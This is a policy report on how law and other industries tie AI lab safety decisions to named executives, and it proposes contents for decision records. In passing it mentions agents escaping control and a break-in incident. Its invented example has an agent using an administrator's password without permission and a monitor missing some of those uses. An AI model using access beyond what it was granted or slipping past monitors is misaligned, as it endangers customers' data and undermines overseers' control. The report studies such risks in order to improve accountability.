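The FRONTIER Act could change what outsiders know about a lab's safety decisions. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt, a requirement that would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, and those rules make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

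Congress has not passed the bill. At the end of September, Duball said that Congress was at an impasse on AI and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Florida's September 2026 proposal for criminal liability is separate from the state's criminal investigation of OpenAI. The proposal is not law, and the state legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027. Under such a law, prosecutors could charge an executive directly only if the offence applied to individuals as well as companies.

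The same applies to the push in the US Senate for civil and criminal liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, covers only civil liability. It would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer under federal product liability law. The developer is normally a company, so a successful claim would not usually establish which executive was at fault.

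### The White House agreement

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Sam Altman, who has the final say on releases under OpenAI's framework, did not sign.

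The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and to have independent outside auditors assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board would review the auditors' reports. The controls include monitoring what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and giving the staff who oversee this monitoring enough power to stop models from hacking other systems.

The executives signed a general promise, not a decision about a particular model. If Google released an unsafe model next year, Pichai's signature on the agreement would not show that he had approved the release. The published promises do not commit the companies to naming the executive responsible for the controls.

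The agreement also has no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. The text leaves open turning the steps into law later. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of those steps.

### What executives sign when a lab sells shares

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, which brought its executives under much older securities rules about who must sign company filings. To sell shares to the US public, a company files a registration statement that describes its business and risks. The chief executive, the chief financial officer, the chief accounting officer and a majority of the directors must sign it.

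If the registration statement contains a false statement that matters to investors, or leaves out an important fact, people who bought the shares can sue everyone who signed it and every director. Individuals, but not the company, can defend the claim by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true.

Anthropic's prospectus, the part of the filing that investors receive, warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over the company's chatbots, according to Duball. It also warns that errors, misalignment or security flaws in more autonomous models could have real-world consequences.

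The signers vouch that such statements are accurate and complete, not that the models are safe. Suppose a lab told investors that it tested every model for dangerous hacking abilities before release, when it had skipped the tests on its latest one. Its directors could owe investors damages even if the model had hurt nobody. If the lab had accurately warned investors that its agents might break into other companies' systems, and one later did, investors would probably have no claim over that warning. The companies it broke into would have to rely on other laws.

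Executives must keep signing after a company sells its securities. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and the accounts are fair. Under the Act's criminal provision, a chief executive who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty for doing so wilfully.

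They also certify that the company has disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting important information to the executives who decide what to tell investors. These controls could help trace safety decisions. In 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, penalised First American, a property insurer, over a flaw that had exposed customers' documents. Its security staff had found the flaw months earlier, but the executives who made public statements about it did not know that. The company paid the penalty, which was less than $500,000. A listed lab whose engineers noticed escaped agents in May but whose executives first heard in July could face similar questions if the incident mattered to investors.

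These certificates seem to do little to reveal who approves a model. The chief executives of Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have signed them for years, yet neither company's safety framework makes clear who approves a release. Altman does not have to sign them because OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded.

Like the Sarbanes-Oxley system, the White House agreement uses internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But it leaves out the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, which a chief executive must sign and can be prosecuted over.

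### The FTC's demand for testimony

Executives may also have to explain their decisions to a regulator. In October 2026, Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. It had already issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The FTC can question witnesses under oath about possible unfair or deceptive business practices. If a lab publicly promised to follow certain safety procedures, investigators could ask an executive about who decided to depart from them and why. The agency can also sue executives personally if they took part in a deceptive practice or had authority to control it, but to recover money from them, it generally has to prove that they knew about the deception.

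The FTC can demand testimony without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. It normally questions witnesses in private, so it may learn who made a safety decision without the public finding out.

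## How do other industries attach decisions to named people, and has it worked?

UK banks must tell their regulators which executive is responsible for each part of the business, and the regulators can fine an executive who fails to take reasonable steps to keep that part within the rules. Military aviation, high-rise housing and civil aviation have related arrangements. Few studies have tested whether arrangements like these change decisions. One of the most useful is about bankers who married in the nineteenth century.

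### The Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission examined standards in banking and why senior bankers had rarely faced penalties. It concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that they had escaped by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now also covers insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

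A firm needs a regulator's approval before it puts someone in a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. The firm checks whether the candidate is honest and competent enough for the job, then the regulator does the same. The FCA (2026) reported that it had decided 99.7% of applications within the three-month legal limit. Formal refusals are rare, partly because firms withdraw applications that look likely to fail.

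With the application, the firm submits a statement of responsibilities, which lists what the candidate will be in charge of. The regulators prescribe some of these responsibilities, such as the firm's policies against financial crime, and the firm must assign each one to someone. The firm must also submit a new statement when the person's responsibilities change significantly. The regulator therefore has a dated description of the executive's job before anything goes wrong.

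The firm also keeps a management responsibilities map for the whole business, showing who reports to whom and what each committee decides. A supervisor can use it to look for responsibilities assigned to two people or to nobody. Such a map would have helped Anton Valukas, who often could not establish who sat on the committees that discussed General Motors' ignition switch.

When a senior manager leaves, the firm must take reasonable steps to give the successor the information they need, including about unresolved problems. Many firms ask the person leaving to write a handover note. The note helps the successor and is evidence of what both people knew when the job changed hands. That makes it harder for executives to outrun their mistakes, as the managers Robert Jackall studied put it.

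Senior managers also have a personal duty to try to prevent breaches in the activities they are in charge of. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the responsible manager is guilty of misconduct if they did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. The law Parliament passed in 2013 would have made managers prove that they had taken those steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016, so the regulator has to prove that they did not. Separate conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively and make sure it meets regulatory standards, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

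This rule is more lenient than the US one under which John Park was convicted over rodents in his warehouse, because a manager who took sensible precautions is not liable even if the precautions failed. The usual penalties are a fine and a ban from the industry. A separate offence of recklessly causing a bank to fail carries up to seven years in prison, but no prosecution for it is publicly known.

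### The case against TSB's chief information officer

The PRA used these documents against Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) explains the case in detail.

Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bid for TSB in 2015. TSB's systems still ran on a platform belonging to Lloyds, TSB's former owner. TSB decided to move them to a new version of Sabadell's platform, which Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain before he joined TSB in October 2015.

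TSB planned to switch in November 2017, but the work ran late and Abarca played a key part in postponing the switch. TSB switched over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. The customer data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the problems reached all 550 branches. TSB could not realistically go back to the Lloyds platform. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

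SABIS depended on 85 suppliers that had no direct contract with TSB, and regarded four of them as critical. On 4 April, SABIS asked those four to confirm in writing that they were ready. Three replied by the next day, when SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt "comfortable" the few remaining tests would give no cause for concern. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give Lloyds notice that TSB was leaving. All but one of these assurances mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

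Abarca did not ask SABIS or the suppliers for an update. In an attestation dated 17 April, he told the board that his department was ready. The other executives on TSB's main committee gave attestations with identical wording, but Abarca's had an extra paragraph, in which he wrote that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready and that he was "satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He did not explain why. The attestation went into a 972-page memo for the board meeting of 18 April. SABIS's letter was in an online data room, and nobody put it in the board's papers.

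The PRA concluded that Abarca had not taken steps that a reasonable chief information officer would have taken. Some services, including the mobile app and cash machines, had moved to the new platform early and run into trouble. In October 2017, Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the defects and that recovery had been too slow. The PRA found that he should then have made sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job. He should also have found out which preparations SABIS and its suppliers had completed, and whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' promises or merely passed them on.

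| Document | What it established |
|---|---|
| Statement of responsibilities | Abarca was in charge of TSB's IT and of designing and managing the migration |
| Management responsibilities map | He was accountable for building the migration programme and carrying it out |
| Written split of outsourcing duties | Two senior managers shared responsibility for outsourcing, and SABIS was Abarca's part |
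| Register of major risks | He owned the risk that the migration would make TSB's operations unstable |
| Executives' report of October 2017 | He knew about the problems with services that had already moved |
| SABIS's letter of 5 April 2018 | Some tests were unfinished, and part of the assurance was a prediction |
| Attestation of 17 April 2018 | He told the board it could rely on SABIS, without giving reasons |

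The first four documents made it almost impossible for Abarca to argue that supervising SABIS was someone else's job. The letter and the attestation were probably decisive, because comparing them shows how little he had to support his assurance. A page explaining why he trusted SABIS might have helped him, because the PRA would then have had to show that his reasons were bad, which is harder than pointing out that he gave none.

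The PRA fined Abarca £81,620. It started from £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and took off 30% because he agreed to settle. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. TSB had already agreed to pay the PRA £18.9 million. The notice to Abarca is dated 13 April 2023, almost five years after the migration.

Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested whether the PRA had applied the right standard. He is the only individual the regulators are known to have penalised over the migration, although the board made the final decision to go ahead. Macfarlanes, a law firm, pointed out that the PRA had criticised an assurance Abarca personally gave. The case therefore doesn't establish whether senior managers would be liable for their subordinates' failings.

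### Reforms

The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists a first round of changes, most of which took effect on 24 April. They include adjustments to the rules on statements of responsibilities, firm-wide maps and the catch-all function under which the PRA approved Abarca.

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out larger changes, which need an Act of Parliament. The plan would let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval first. People appointed this way would have the same duties as any other senior manager. Parliament would also repeal the detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities, leaving the regulators to set their own.

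Lawyers have warned that allowing firms to vet some of their own senior managers could let in unsuitable people, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The regulators could still require approval for particular firms.

The changes to statements could matter more for tracing decisions. Firms told HM Treasury that it was disproportionate to submit a new statement for a temporary delegation, a different reporting line or interim cover. They have a point about the paperwork, but if a deputy approves something while the executive is on leave, an investigator relying on the filed statement will identify the wrong person. Some respondents suggested that firms could record such changes internally, which would solve the problem if firms kept those records.

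Much of the burden comes from a separate part of the regime, which requires firms to certify every year that certain staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. In October, the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA estimates that its proposals could save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026).

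### When a bank uses AI

The FCA says it relies on the Senior Managers Regime and its general rules about treating customers well to oversee AI. UK regulators have not created a separate system of responsibility for it. None of the regime's prescribed responsibilities covers AI, as Addleshaw Goddard points out, so each firm has to decide which senior manager is in charge of it. That could be the head of technology, the head of risk or whoever runs the business that uses the system.

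The FCA's *The Mills Review* (2026) considered what will happen to retail finance as AI becomes more autonomous. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, summarise its five levels of autonomy:

1. **Operator.** The AI helps when asked.
2. **Collaborator.** A person and the AI plan and act together.
3. **Consultant.** The AI leads and a person guides it.
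4. **Approver.** The AI prepares the work and a person signs off the key steps.
5. **Observer.** The AI carries out approved actions while a person monitors it.

The review found that the Senior Managers Regime works well at the first three levels. At the last two, it could become difficult to identify the senior manager who is really responsible, and for that manager to prove they took reasonable steps. The review suggested clearer guidance on those steps, but no new senior management role. No respondent wanted to change the basic model.

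Firms still lack a clear answer on how "reasonable steps" applies, which CMS's *The Mills Review* describes as an open question. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026, and LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability among the subjects they cover. But David Rundle, a lawyer at the firm BCLP, complained that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in late November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

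Kirk and colleagues advise firms to write down what the person "in the loop" is supposed to do, when they can intervene and whom they should alert, because simply saying that a person remains in the loop is unlikely to be enough.

A bank is responsible for a model's results, whichever company made the model. If a bank buys a lending agent built on a frontier lab's model and the agent unlawfully turns down customers, a named person at the bank may have to explain why they trusted the lab's test results. That person would be in roughly the same position as Abarca, with the lab in the role of SABIS. Nobody at the lab would need a regulator's approval or a statement of responsibilities unless the lab was itself an authorised financial firm.

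### Duty holders in military aviation

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined the causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft but left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Officials at the Ministry of Defence and an independent adviser still accepted it. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name and found that responsibility for airworthiness had become too complicated and diffuse.

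The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and gave named officers, called duty holders, personal responsibility for the risk to life from flying. There are three levels of duty holder. The first is typically the commander of a base or force, the second a more senior commander and the third the head of the service. A duty holder must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If they can't, they must stop the flying or refer the risk to the duty holder above.

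Referring a risk to a senior officer gives them a decision to make and establishes the date from which they knew about it. In June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI judged that a suspicious run did not have to stop. Under a system like this, they would have known which risks they could accept themselves and who had to decide about the others.

### The golden thread

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. The engineer Judith Hackitt reviewed the building rules for the government in *Building a Safer Future* (2018). She found confusion about who was responsible for safety, and poor records of how tall buildings had been built and altered. She proposed a "golden thread", a digital record that starts with the design and stays up to date for as long as people use the building.

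The Building Safety Act 2022 requires every occupied high-rise residential building in England to have an accountable person. That person must assess the risks of fire and structural collapse, take all reasonable steps to control them, and keep records. If several organisations own parts of the building, one is the principal accountable person and registers the building with the regulator.

The accountable "person" is often a company, so the Act identifies which organisation has to explain a decision, but not necessarily which of its executives made it. A prosecutor who wants to charge a director has to prove consent, connivance or neglect, as under older UK statutes.

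The record itself may be the more useful idea for AI labs. After first approving a model, labs retrain it, connect it to new tools or alter its safeguards. A safety report from launch day therefore soon becomes as unreliable as a tower's original drawings after new cladding is added.

### The accountable executive in civil aviation

International aviation rules require airlines and other aviation companies to identify an accountable executive. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration requires this person to have final authority over operations, control the money and staff, and remain ultimately accountable for safety even when the company delegates the safety work.

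Control of the budget is a good test of whether someone has the power to act. A lab could give its head of safety the job of stopping dangerous training runs, but if another executive controls the computers and the release schedule, the head of safety will need that executive's cooperation.

Naming an executive does not guarantee that anybody records what happens on the factory floor. Boeing already had a safety management system based on these rules when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that workers at a Boeing factory had removed the panel and put it back without the bolts that held it in place. Nobody had made the required record of its removal, and the NTSB could not establish who had done the work.

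### What the Senior Managers Regime has achieved

Disasters are rare, so it is hard to measure whether military duty holders or the golden thread have prevented any. There is more evidence on banks. In its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the PRA reported that about 95% of those it surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on behaviour in the industry.

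But the PRA was evaluating its own regime by surveying people whose appointments it could approve or refuse. The survey cannot show how they would have behaved without the regime. Rules on capital and bonuses also became stricter in the same years, which might also have improved conduct.

HM Treasury was less positive about parts of the regime in 2026, concluding that several of the legal requirements brought no further improvement in governance or conduct. This conclusion mostly concerned paperwork, and it drew on a decade of experience, an earlier call for evidence and 58 consultation responses, many of them from firms that would save money if the rules changed.

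Enforcement figures are difficult to interpret too. Macfarlanes cites FCA figures showing 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, six years after the regime began. Published penalties have been much rarer. In 2018, the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The FCA later banned him over a letter that misled it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. Both cases concerned his own conduct rather than how he ran the bank, so Abarca's case is more relevant to a safety decision.

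Few fines could mean that managers have become more careful or that they have little to fear, and a count of cases cannot show which. The count also leaves out any manager who took an extra precaution because their name was on a statement, which is the effect the regime was supposed to have.

### Signatures on company accounts

Researchers have also studied what happened when US executives had to certify their companies' accounts. In June 2002, shortly before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate. If investors found these oaths informative, share prices should have moved when executives signed or failed to sign.

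Two studies of this order reached different results. Hsihui Chang and colleagues, in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), found that shares in companies whose executives certified their accounts rose more than expected. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found no unusual market reaction. Both measured what investors believed, which may not reflect whether executives checked the accounts more carefully.

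Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys studied company accounts from 1987 to 2005 in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). Managers can make profits look better by adjusting accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. After Sarbanes-Oxley passed in 2002, companies relied less on accounting adjustments and more on changes to the business.

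The study cannot isolate the effect of the signature, because Sarbanes-Oxley also brought tougher auditing and internal controls, and Enron's collapse had caused widespread alarm. But the switch from one method to another is a useful warning for labs. If an executive has to certify that a model passed a list of tests, staff may focus on those tests and neglect dangers they don't cover.

Prosecutors have found the certificates hard to use against chief executives. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first to face trial for false certification. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

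### Bankers with something to lose

*For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, tests the effect of bankers' personal exposure to losses in nineteenth-century New England. People who ran banks there usually owned shares in them, and shareholders could have to pay extra if the bank failed. A husband's creditors could traditionally take property that his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected this property, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers in similar jobs could therefore have different amounts to lose, depending on when they married.

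The researchers compared banks between 1867 and 1880 and found that those whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital. These banks were also more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing doubtful loans, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effect was strongest where the banker's wife was relatively rich, as one would expect if the protected money was the cause. The researchers found no sign that the extra risk-taking led to more investment in the surrounding county.

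This is better evidence than a survey, because bankers are unlikely to have chosen when to marry in order to run a riskier bank. But their situation was very different from that of an executive at a frontier lab. The bankers stood to lose family money when their own bank failed, whereas an AI executive's decision may mainly hurt strangers, and modern executives usually have insurance. The study is also about financial exposure, so it cannot show that merely putting a name on a document would have made the bankers more careful.

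*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), by Felipe Aldunate and colleagues, found a similar pattern among around 4,200 banks in neighbouring US states during the Great Depression. Banks were 29% more likely to get into serious trouble in states where shareholders could lose only what they had invested than in states where they could lose more. The study looked at owners' liability, not officers', though at small banks they were often the same people.

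In 2001, Nevada sharply reduced the circumstances in which officers and directors could owe damages. In *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014), Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that companies incorporated there were 30–40% more likely than others to publish accounts they later had to correct. But companies choose where to incorporate, so the law may have attracted careless managers and companies with something to hide without changing how they behaved.

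Together, the historical studies make it fairly likely that people take fewer risks when more of their own money is at stake. There is much less evidence that naming a responsible manager has the same effect when the likely penalty is small, late or covered by someone else.

### What AI labs could adopt

A lab could copy most of the bank documents without waiting for a law. It could write a statement of responsibilities for each senior executive, draw a map showing how the jobs fit together, and give each serious risk an owner. At OpenAI, for example, one executive might own the risk that an agent escapes from a test, including during training runs. If that person had been required to attest that restarting evaluations on 7 July was safe, they would have had a reason to ask what the earlier security alerts had found. The TSB case suggests that the decision-maker should receive the evidence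 along with the attestation.

This need not be expensive. Much of the banks' paperwork comes from certifying more junior staff, and a lab could leave that out and cover perhaps a dozen executives. Individual accountability may make recruitment harder. Several financial firms told HM Treasury that it put off candidates from abroad, particularly from the United States, where most frontier labs are based.

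The regulator would be harder to replace. No authority approves the people who run frontier labs, so none can refuse an unsuitable candidate or require a lab to fill a gap in its map. There may also be no copy outside the lab of who was responsible for what, so a lab could quietly rewrite its statements after an incident. Filing the statements with a state office or the EU's AI Office would prevent that, even if the office had no power to approve anyone. The White House agreement's board committees could also receive copies, but those committees are part of the companies.

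Frontier AI also lacks standards for judging executives' decisions. When the PRA judged Abarca, it had rules on outsourcing that applied to every bank. It had also published guidance for senior managers that gave failing to monitor an outside supplier as an example of poor conduct. Other banks had chief information officers who had supervised large IT projects, so the PRA could judge what a competent one would do.

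A lab executive deciding how many hours of testing are enough for a new model has much less guidance. Each lab writes its own framework and can change it, and experts disagree about what the tests prove. A regulator applying "reasonable steps" to that decision might accept almost anything, or might judge the decision by its outcome. The FCA has run the Senior Managers Regime for ten years and is still working out what counts as reasonable steps when a bank's AI acts largely on its own.

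Some steps are less debatable. Before approving a release, an executive can read the test results, ask which tests are unfinished and find out whether anyone has checked the answers. The PRA faulted Abarca for relying on a letter that anyone could see, without advanced computer science, was partly a promise.

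## What should a record of a safety decision contain?

A lab needs a decision record to show what an executive decided on a particular day and why. The lab writes the record before the decision takes effect, naming the decision owner and stating the evidence, the objections and the reasons. A bank's statement of responsibilities shows only which executive was in charge of what.

### The October 2026 proposal

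Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to record every consequential decision before anyone acts on it. The record should show who provided evidence, who objected in advance and on what grounds, who made the decision, and whether the lab could still halt or reverse it. Staff would add the outcome later, so the record has to stay open for additions.

The decision's owner must be a named person, not a committee or a job title, and must be senior enough to be held accountable for it. The record must also include a challenge to the decision from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on it going through, and show whether the owner accepted, overrode or ignored that challenge.

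A supervisor reads the whole record, and the public reads a summary. Rosenbacke and colleagues imagine the supervisor as an independent team inside each lab, with an employee's access, its own funding and the authority to halt certain actions, though no lab has such a team yet. The summary shows that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor keeps the challengers' names confidential so that junior staff can object without suffering for it. If the lab withholds anything else from the summary, it must give a reason and an end date.

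A serious accident, or good evidence that the process failed, would trigger a public review. The reviewers would judge how the owner made the decision, not how it turned out. They would ask whether the owner disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic.

The proposal describes how it could fail if a lab adopted only half of it. A lab might keep careful records that never have consequences, in which case "the name is decoration". Or staff might log a real objection after the decision, so the record would prove that somebody heard the dissent but not that it could have changed the decision.

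Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, and no lab has tried the scheme. The paper also leaves open how a lab should handle delegation, emergencies, departing executives and storage. A lab could fill those gaps with the following rules.

### Which decisions need a record

Records should cover decisions made during development, because records of public releases alone would miss most of the important ones. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in a blog post, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that checking the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want records of earlier decisions, such as which training environments a lab filtered.

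No lab could write a full record for each of the thousands of technical choices behind a model. A workable rule is to require one when a choice removes a protection, extends what a model can reach or closes a warning. That would cover:

- starting a training run above a size set in the safety framework
- running a test with safeguards off, or without the usual monitoring
- giving a model access to the internet, to the lab's own systems or to a new group of staff
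- dropping or shortening a safety test, or changing its pass mark
- classing a security alert or a failed test as minor
- letting a run continue after an alarm, or restarting it
- releasing a model, or weakening the safeguards on one already released.

The length of a record can vary. A release might need several pages, while closing an alert might need only five lines on what staff saw, what they concluded, who closed it and what would make them look again. Short entries are still useful if people can search them. Anyone approving OpenAI's restart on 7 July could have searched for "Artifactory" and found the observations from May and June.

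Managers could avoid the rule by splitting a large change into small ones, so related changes within a month should count as one decision. They could also avoid it by never deciding. If a safety problem is still open after, say, 14 days, it should go to a named executive, who must either fix it or record a decision to wait.

### One owner, and how far they can delegate

Each record should name one decision owner, even if other people must agree to the decision. Where two officers decide together, as at Anthropic, each should record their own position, and the framework should specify in advance which of them will answer questions about the result.

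An executive who delegates decisions should name the delegate in writing beforehand, describe which decisions are covered and set an end date. The delegate becomes the decision owner and cannot pass the power on. The record also names the executive, who chose the delegate and set the limits. At OpenAI, where the chief executive can designate anybody, an investigator would need only a dated list of designations to find out who held the power on a given day.

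Some decisions should stay with senior officers, most obviously those to override an objection from the lab's own testers or to accept a risk above a danger threshold. The decision owner should also not be the person who produced the evidence, because that person would be judging their own work.

### Reasons, objections and conditions

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), by an independent researcher, proposes a test for whether a record contains enough. A reader who has only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it does and does not cover, repeat the reasoning (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. The record must also be true. The paper's examples are dataset labels, advertising images and changes to clinical trials, but the test suits a model release well.

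Brandes also examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts, as EU law requires. He looked for an explanation of why the matter was unsettled, what the decision depended on, whether anyone could repeat it and how to challenge it. Only two of the 25 addressed any of these in the platform's own words. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so the exact count is debatable. Still, the result suggests that organisations with a duty to give reasons will leave out the parts that help a critic unless a rule requires them.

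A lab's record should include the test results as they stood on the day of the decision, along with what they do not show. It should describe the risk that remains after all the safeguards, in numbers where possible, and identify who would be harmed if it came about. The decision's owner should also have to write down why they judged the risks acceptable, including any commercial reason for not waiting.

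The record should include objections in the objector's own words. If the decision's owner paraphrases them, "the monitor missed two of three" can easily become "some concerns about monitoring". The owner should answer the objections in writing before the decision takes effect.

The owner should also write down what would change the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests several exercises that a company could record for later audit. In one, the decision-maker writes a one-paragraph justification, and an independent colleague unfamiliar with the case judges it. In another, a pre-mortem, the team imagines a bad outcome and traces it back to the factors it most likely misjudged. A pre-mortem can supply the conditions for reopening a decision. Each condition should be measurable, and someone should be assigned to watch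 for it.

Finally, the record should list what the approval does not cover. Brandes points out that later readers interpret status words too broadly, so that "released" comes to mean "cleared for any use". Without this list, if an executive approves a model for office software, colleagues may assume the approval also covers hospitals.

### Emergencies and departures

Anyone with the authority to stop a run should be able to do so immediately, without writing a record first, but they should write one within 24 hours. Restarting the run should require a full record beforehand, so that the paperwork delays only the riskier choice.

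Sometimes an emergency requires a lab to act quickly, for example to replace a broken safeguard within the hour. The decision's owner can dictate two sentences to a colleague, who notes the time. The owner can then complete the record the next day. The approval should lapse after three days unless the owner renews it in the normal way. The lab should count how often it uses this route, because a busy team will be tempted to call ordinary decisions emergencies.

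An owner may leave while some conditions in their records still need monitoring. A lab could go further than the handover notes common in UK finance by having the successor sign for each open record and choose whether to keep, change or reopen the decision. The original owner's name stays on the record because the successor did not make the decision. Until the successor signs, the departing owner's manager is responsible for monitoring the conditions.

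### Timestamps, storage and access

US courts judge a federal agency's action by the reasons it gave when it acted, and distrust reasons it supplies later. Brandes applies the same idea to decision records, and one of his automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. He concedes that a timestamp is just another statement in the record and could be made up.

A lab can make it harder to alter or backdate a record by using a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single character of the document produces a different code. If the lab sends the code to an outside body when the owner completes the record, that body can later confirm that the record existed at that time and has not changed. The code itself reveals nothing about the contents. The lab adds corrections as dated entries and numbers its records consecutively, so that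 a deletion leaves a gap.

These measures can't establish that a record was honest when it was written. Brandes shows that a false record passes every automatic check he designed, and argues that no procedure that uses only the record could tell it from a true one. A reader has to compare the record with other evidence, such as the raw test data or the objector's memory.

Decision records need to be kept for years because investigations are slow. The UK regulator fined TSB's Carlos Abarca for a failure that had happened almost five years earlier. The EU code's minimum retention period is ten years from a model's launch. For decision records, ten years from the model's withdrawal would be safer, because a model may stay in use for a long time. The evidence a record cites has to be kept as long as the record itself.

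Access can follow the proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues, but staff who work on the model also need to see its conditions and limits, or they will not notice when they are about to break one. Withholding objectors' names may protect them less than it seems to. For example, if a lab has only one team that tests long-running agents, a summary that mentions an objection about such agents identifies that team.

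### A completed record

Ostrel, an invented lab, wants to release an agent that maintains customers' databases. Its record might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 2027-061, completed on 12 March 2027 at 16:10. Release planned for 15 March at 09:00. |
| Decision | Release Ostrel 4 to business customers. |
| Owner and authority | Helen Marsh, chief product officer. The chief executive delegated releases below the highest danger level to her on 4 January, until 30 June. |
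| Evidence | Samuel Osei's team ran 500 maintenance tasks with an administrator's password left within reach. The agent used the password without permission in 9 of them. The monitor blocked it in 7 of the 9. Results attached as of 11 March. |
| What the evidence does not show | No task lasted more than two hours. Some customers want to run the agent for days. |
| Objection | Ines Duarte, evaluation researcher, 10 March: "I did 20 runs of 24 hours. The agent used the password in 3, and the monitor missed 2 of those. We don't know the real rate. Give me four weeks to do 200 runs." |
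| Answer | Marsh overrides the objection, 12 March: "Ines is right that we don't know the rate. I am limiting customers' runs to 8 hours instead of waiting. She will do the 200 runs after release. We have promised three customers a start on 15 March, and that is part of my reason." |
| Risk accepted | Where a password is within reach, the agent may misuse it unblocked in about 1 short task in 250. The rate for runs of two to eight hours is unknown. Customers could lose data. |
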